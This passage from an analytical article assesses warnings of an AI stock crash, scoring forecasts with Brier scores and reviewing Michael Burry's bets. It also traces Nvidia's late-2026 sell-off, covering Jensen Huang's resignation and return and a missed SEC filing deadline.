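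A warning of a large market fall will almost certainly come true eventually if it has no deadline. If an index has a 15 percent chance each year of falling by at least a fifth, the chance of at least one such fall is 56 percent over five years, 80 percent over ten and 96 percent over twenty. A warning without a deadline therefore adds almost nothing to what listeners already know.

Whether a warning came true also depends on the size of the fall and the starting point used to measure it. The Nasdaq fell more than 10 percent from its October 2026 record, which counts as a correction. That fulfils the warnings of October 2025 if the fall is measured from the peak, but the index was still 5 percent higher than on the day of the warnings. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz called the idea of a demand problem "five years from now" absurd, a denial that gives a date but doesn't say how weak demand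 would have to be.

A forecast can be scored if it includes a date, a threshold and a probability. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster every year gives a 60 percent chance of a 20 percent fall within twelve months, and another always gives 15 percent.

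| Forecast | Score in a year with a fall | Score in a year without one | Average if falls come in 15 percent of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 15 percent | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

The alarmed forecaster does much better in the year of the crash, which is when newspapers look for people who predicted it. Over many years, though, this forecaster does better overall only if falls happen in more than 37.5 percent of them. None of the eight statements in the first table included a probability, so none can be evaluated this way.

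### Michael Burry's bets

Burry's warnings are easier to judge than most because he has often put money behind them, at prices that other people can look up.

| Date | Warning or bet | Price at the time | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31, 2023 | "Sell." | Nasdaq 11,585 | Up 31 percent a year later |
| August 14, 2023 | A filing reveals puts on funds that track the Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 | Nasdaq 13,788 | Down 4 percent by the end of September, up 25 percent after a year |
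| November 3, 2025 | A filing reveals puts on Nvidia and Palantir | Nvidia $206.88 | Nvidia down 33 percent by December 4, 2026 |
| June 30, 2026 | Sells Nvidia short | $198.09 | Up about 19 percent by early October, then 30 percent below his price on December 4 |

In 2023, Fortune reported a one-word warning from Michael Burry that gave no date or threshold. Two months after the warning, he admitted he had been wrong. His next bet included puts worth $739 million against the Nasdaq-100 fund (Fortune, 2023). He had closed it by the end of September, before the market's next long rise.

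Such headline sums greatly exaggerate the size of Burry's bets. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Here's How Michael Burry's Shorts Are Doing So Far in 2026* (2026) lists $186.6 million of Nvidia puts and $912 million of Palantir puts at the end of September 2025, but those amounts are the value of the shares the options covered. Burry said the Palantir puts cost him $9.2 million.

Burry was early on chip stocks in general. In April 2026 he wrote that the chip index would "return to Earth" and bought puts that let him sell a chip-stock fund at $330 (Suresh, *Michael Burry Says SOX 'Will Return To Earth'*, 2026). By June 30, when he sold the same fund short, its price was $642.80 (Electrek, *Big Short's Michael Burry discloses new Tesla (TSLA) position*, 2026). From that price, the fund would have had to lose almost half its value before the April puts were worth exercising.

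Michael Burry timed his November trades well. He sold most of his Nvidia puts on Friday, November 20, according to the German market report *Kasse gemacht* (2026). *Michael Burry Cuts Nvidia Puts by 75% Before Stock's 31% Rally* (Mark, 2026) adds that he also ended his bet against chip stocks. Nvidia rose 31 percent the following Monday.

INDmoney (2026), an investment platform, describes Nvidia puts with exercise prices in the low $100s that expire in December 2026 and June 2027. The shares never closed that low, but a put gains value as the share price falls toward the exercise price and as the market gets more volatile. For a June 2027 put with an exercise price of $105, the Black-Scholes formula gives values of about $3 at the end of June, $15 on Friday, November 20 and $5 on Monday, November 23, assuming annual volatility of 50, 70 and 60 percent on those dates. An owner who bought at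 the end of June and sold on the Friday would have received about five times the original stake, while one who waited until Monday would have kept less than a third of the profit.

Nobody can compile Burry's full trading record, because his last filing of holdings covered September 2025 and he has since published only selected trades, to paying subscribers. He also isn't a neutral observer. TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026) reported that, around the time of Nvidia's record, he hoped a crash would stop OpenAI and Anthropic from selling shares to the public. Anthropic went public in November.

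### The autumn of 2026

AI shares had already become erratic in October, but they kept recovering. On October 28 the S&P 500 was within 1.2 percent of its record (Choe, 2026, *S&P 500 pulls within 1.2% of its all-time high*). Most shares in the index fell that day, but gains in Broadcom, Nvidia and other AI companies offset those losses.

On November 4, the day after the American midterm elections, the Dow Jones index rose 3 percent, its best result after a midterm since 1982. The market fell on November 5, which Stanciuc links to voters' support for limits on data centers. The S&P 500 lost 4.4 percent, its worst day since the tariff announcement of April 2025, and the Nasdaq lost 5.5 percent. Nvidia fell 9.3 percent and its rival AMD 17.3 percent. The economic news that day was fairly good and bond yields fell, so neither a weakening economy nor rising interest rates can easily explain the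 drop.

Three days later Nvidia's board opened an investigation of Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore. The two are not related, and US intelligence agencies suspect her of spying for China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026). Jensen Huang resigned on November 12. The S&P 500 fell that day and on each of the next six trading days, even though Nvidia reported record revenue during that stretch. The Federal Reserve's warning about AI debt also came out that week.

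Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23. Its board cited input from senior levels of the US government and said his return posed no risk to national security. Duprey (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang Is Back at Nvidia* that the shares rose 31.48 percent, adding $952 billion to the company's value, more than twice the previous one-day record. The Nasdaq gained 6.5 percent. By the next morning, Nvidia's shares had fallen back almost 6 percent.

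On December 3 Huang testified before the Senate about how Nvidia chips had reached China. The next day Semafor reported that the company would probably miss the deadline for its quarterly report, and The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue target. Nvidia fell 7.8 percent. Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build data centers for OpenAI, fell to its lowest price in more than three years, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, had been up 15 percent in Tokyo before ending the day down 7 percent.

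After the market closed, Nvidia confirmed the delay, its first missed quarterly deadline since 2006. Three days earlier, its finance chief, Colette Kress, had said she still expected to file on time (Inquisitr, *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%*, 2026). According to the notice, senior managers had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top" and had not disclosed relationships as company policy required. Earlier hotline complaints about a former executive had not reached the right people. Nvidia also told investors to stop relying on past assessments of its financial controls, including those by its auditor (Duprey, *Nvidia Just Missed an SEC Filing Deadline for the First Time*, 2026).

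Nvidia fell another 6 percent on Monday, December 7. The next day the Nasdaq recovered slightly to 24,026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher as tech shares recover ahead of Fed decision* (2026). On December 9 the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate to between 4 and 4.25 percent and the market ended mixed, with the Nasdaq doing best, according to Marques's *Wall Street encerra sessão mista com Nasdaq a liderar ganhos* (2026). Nvidia's extension ran out that night. By early afternoon it had still not filed, according to ABC News' *Why Nvidia delayed release of its latest quarterly report* (2026).

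### Correction or crash?

The usual threshold for a crash is a fall of 40 percent within two years. Shares in several AI companies have fallen that far, but the indexes have had only a correction.

| | Peak | Fall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | October 2026 | 12 percent by December 4 | Correction |
| PHLX chip index | October 6, 2026 | About 29 percent by December 4 | Correction |
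| Nvidia | Around October 1, 2026 | 47 percent by November 20, about 41 percent by December 4 | Crash |
| Oracle | September 2025 | At least two-thirds by December 4 | Crash |
| CoreWeave | June 2025 | About two-thirds by mid-November | Crash |

According to *Sharp AI Stocks Sell-Off Leads To S&P 500 Correction* (Faridi, 2026), the S&P 500 also fell into a correction. By December 8 it had recovered part of the loss but was still 5.7 percent below its November 4 close.

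A single company's shares crash much more often than an index does, because nothing offsets bad news about the company. Oracle and CoreWeave are better evidence for the critics. Both depend on borrowed money and a few AI customers, and both peaked in 2025, long before any scandal at Nvidia.

### Surprises and known weaknesses

No critic in the first table predicted that Nvidia's chief executive would resign over a relationship with a suspected spy or return 11 days later, and none named the midterm elections as the date to watch. Burry had questioned the accounts of Nvidia's customers and asked who audited OpenAI, but the accounting problem that emerged was in Nvidia's own controls.

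Nvidia's market value gives a rough idea of how much the leadership crisis mattered. The values for November 5 and December 4 are based on an assumed count of about 24.2 billion shares.

| Date | Market value | Below the record |
|---|---|---|
| Around October 1 | $5.7 trillion | |
| November 5, after the election sell-off | $4.4 trillion | 23 percent |
| November 20, before Huang's return | $3.0 trillion | 47 percent |
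| November 23, after his return | $4.0 trillion | 30 percent |
| December 4 | $3.4 trillion | 41 percent |

Nvidia had lost nearly $2.7 trillion in market value by November 20, and Huang's return restored about 36 percent of that loss. If his return exactly reversed the damage from his resignation, the other 64 percent would have had other causes. This estimate is crude, because short sellers rushing to buy back shares probably made the jump larger, and his return left the investigation and export questions unresolved. But even a generous allowance for the scandal leaves a fall of more than a quarter unexplained.

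In late 2025 Burry called OpenAI "the linchpin" of the boom. A year later, a report that its revenue was flat hurt Oracle, CoreWeave and SoftBank on a single day, which is good evidence that he was right about how much depends on the company. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, had warned that if AI demand merely stopped accelerating, the industry would soon have too much capacity and lenders would lose money. OpenAI's revenue has stalled and Anthropic's growth has slowed, but computing power is still scarce, so the excess capacity and lending losses he predicted have yet to appear.

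Other arguments from the same critics have done badly. Burry wrote that "true end demand is ridiculously small," which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's $17 billion of revenue in one quarter. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and MIT research fellow, said in November 2025 that AI's improvement had "more or less ground to a halt." Models then improved even faster in 2026. A sceptic who sold Nvidia for Kedrosky's reason would have made money a year later even though the reason was wrong, so the share price alone can't show whether a critic's argument was right.

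### Deflating bubble or passing sell-off?

Two days after the election sell-off, the Financial Times columnist Katie Martin wrote in *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?* (2026) that any reasonable person can see the hallmarks of an unsustainable party. The Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) describes concerns that go much deeper than Huang, about whether AI can produce enough profit to justify the chips and data centers. Duprey similarly argued the day after Huang's return that it did nothing to help Nvidia's customers earn back what they had spent on chips.

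Faridi takes the milder view that even strong long-term trends can be abruptly interrupted, and this year's market somewhat supports that. AI companies drove the market to new highs at the start of June, according to ABC News' *Wall Street inches to more records thanks to booming AI stocks* (2026). AI stocks then dipped, but by July 6 a rebound had brought the S&P 500 within 1 percent of its record, according to the Associated Press' *Rebounding AI stocks send the S&P 500 within 1% of its record* (2026). Anyone who had predicted the end of the boom at each dip would have been wrong several times before November.

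The autumn fall is larger and has lasted longer than those dips, and it is concentrated in a small group of companies. On December 4 the S&P 500 dropped 1.5 percent although more of its shares rose than fell, the reverse of what happened on October 28. A panic about the whole economy would have lowered the share prices of far more companies. This pattern is reassuring for people who own few technology shares, but it fits a deflating AI bubble just as well as a passing scare.

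The hyperscalers' share prices are ambiguous evidence too. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost only 2 to 4 percent on November 5, and Microsoft rose nearly 4 percent on December 8. Investors may still trust the largest buyers of chips. But these shares could also hold up in a slump that ruined a chip maker's sales, because spending less on data centers would leave the hyperscalers with more cash.

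Nvidia's late report probably explains little of the decline in AI shares by itself. The research firm Citrini found that betting against late filers typically gains about 7 percent before costs over nine months, relative to an index of smaller companies, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia is scrambling to beat an SEC filing deadline* (2026). The results vary a lot. Nvidia's shares fell by more than that typical gain on December 4 alone.

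The jump of November 23 is also weak evidence about which view is right. The Nasdaq's largest one-day rise, 14 percent, came on January 3, 2001, in the middle of the dot-com crash. The index then lost another 57 percent.
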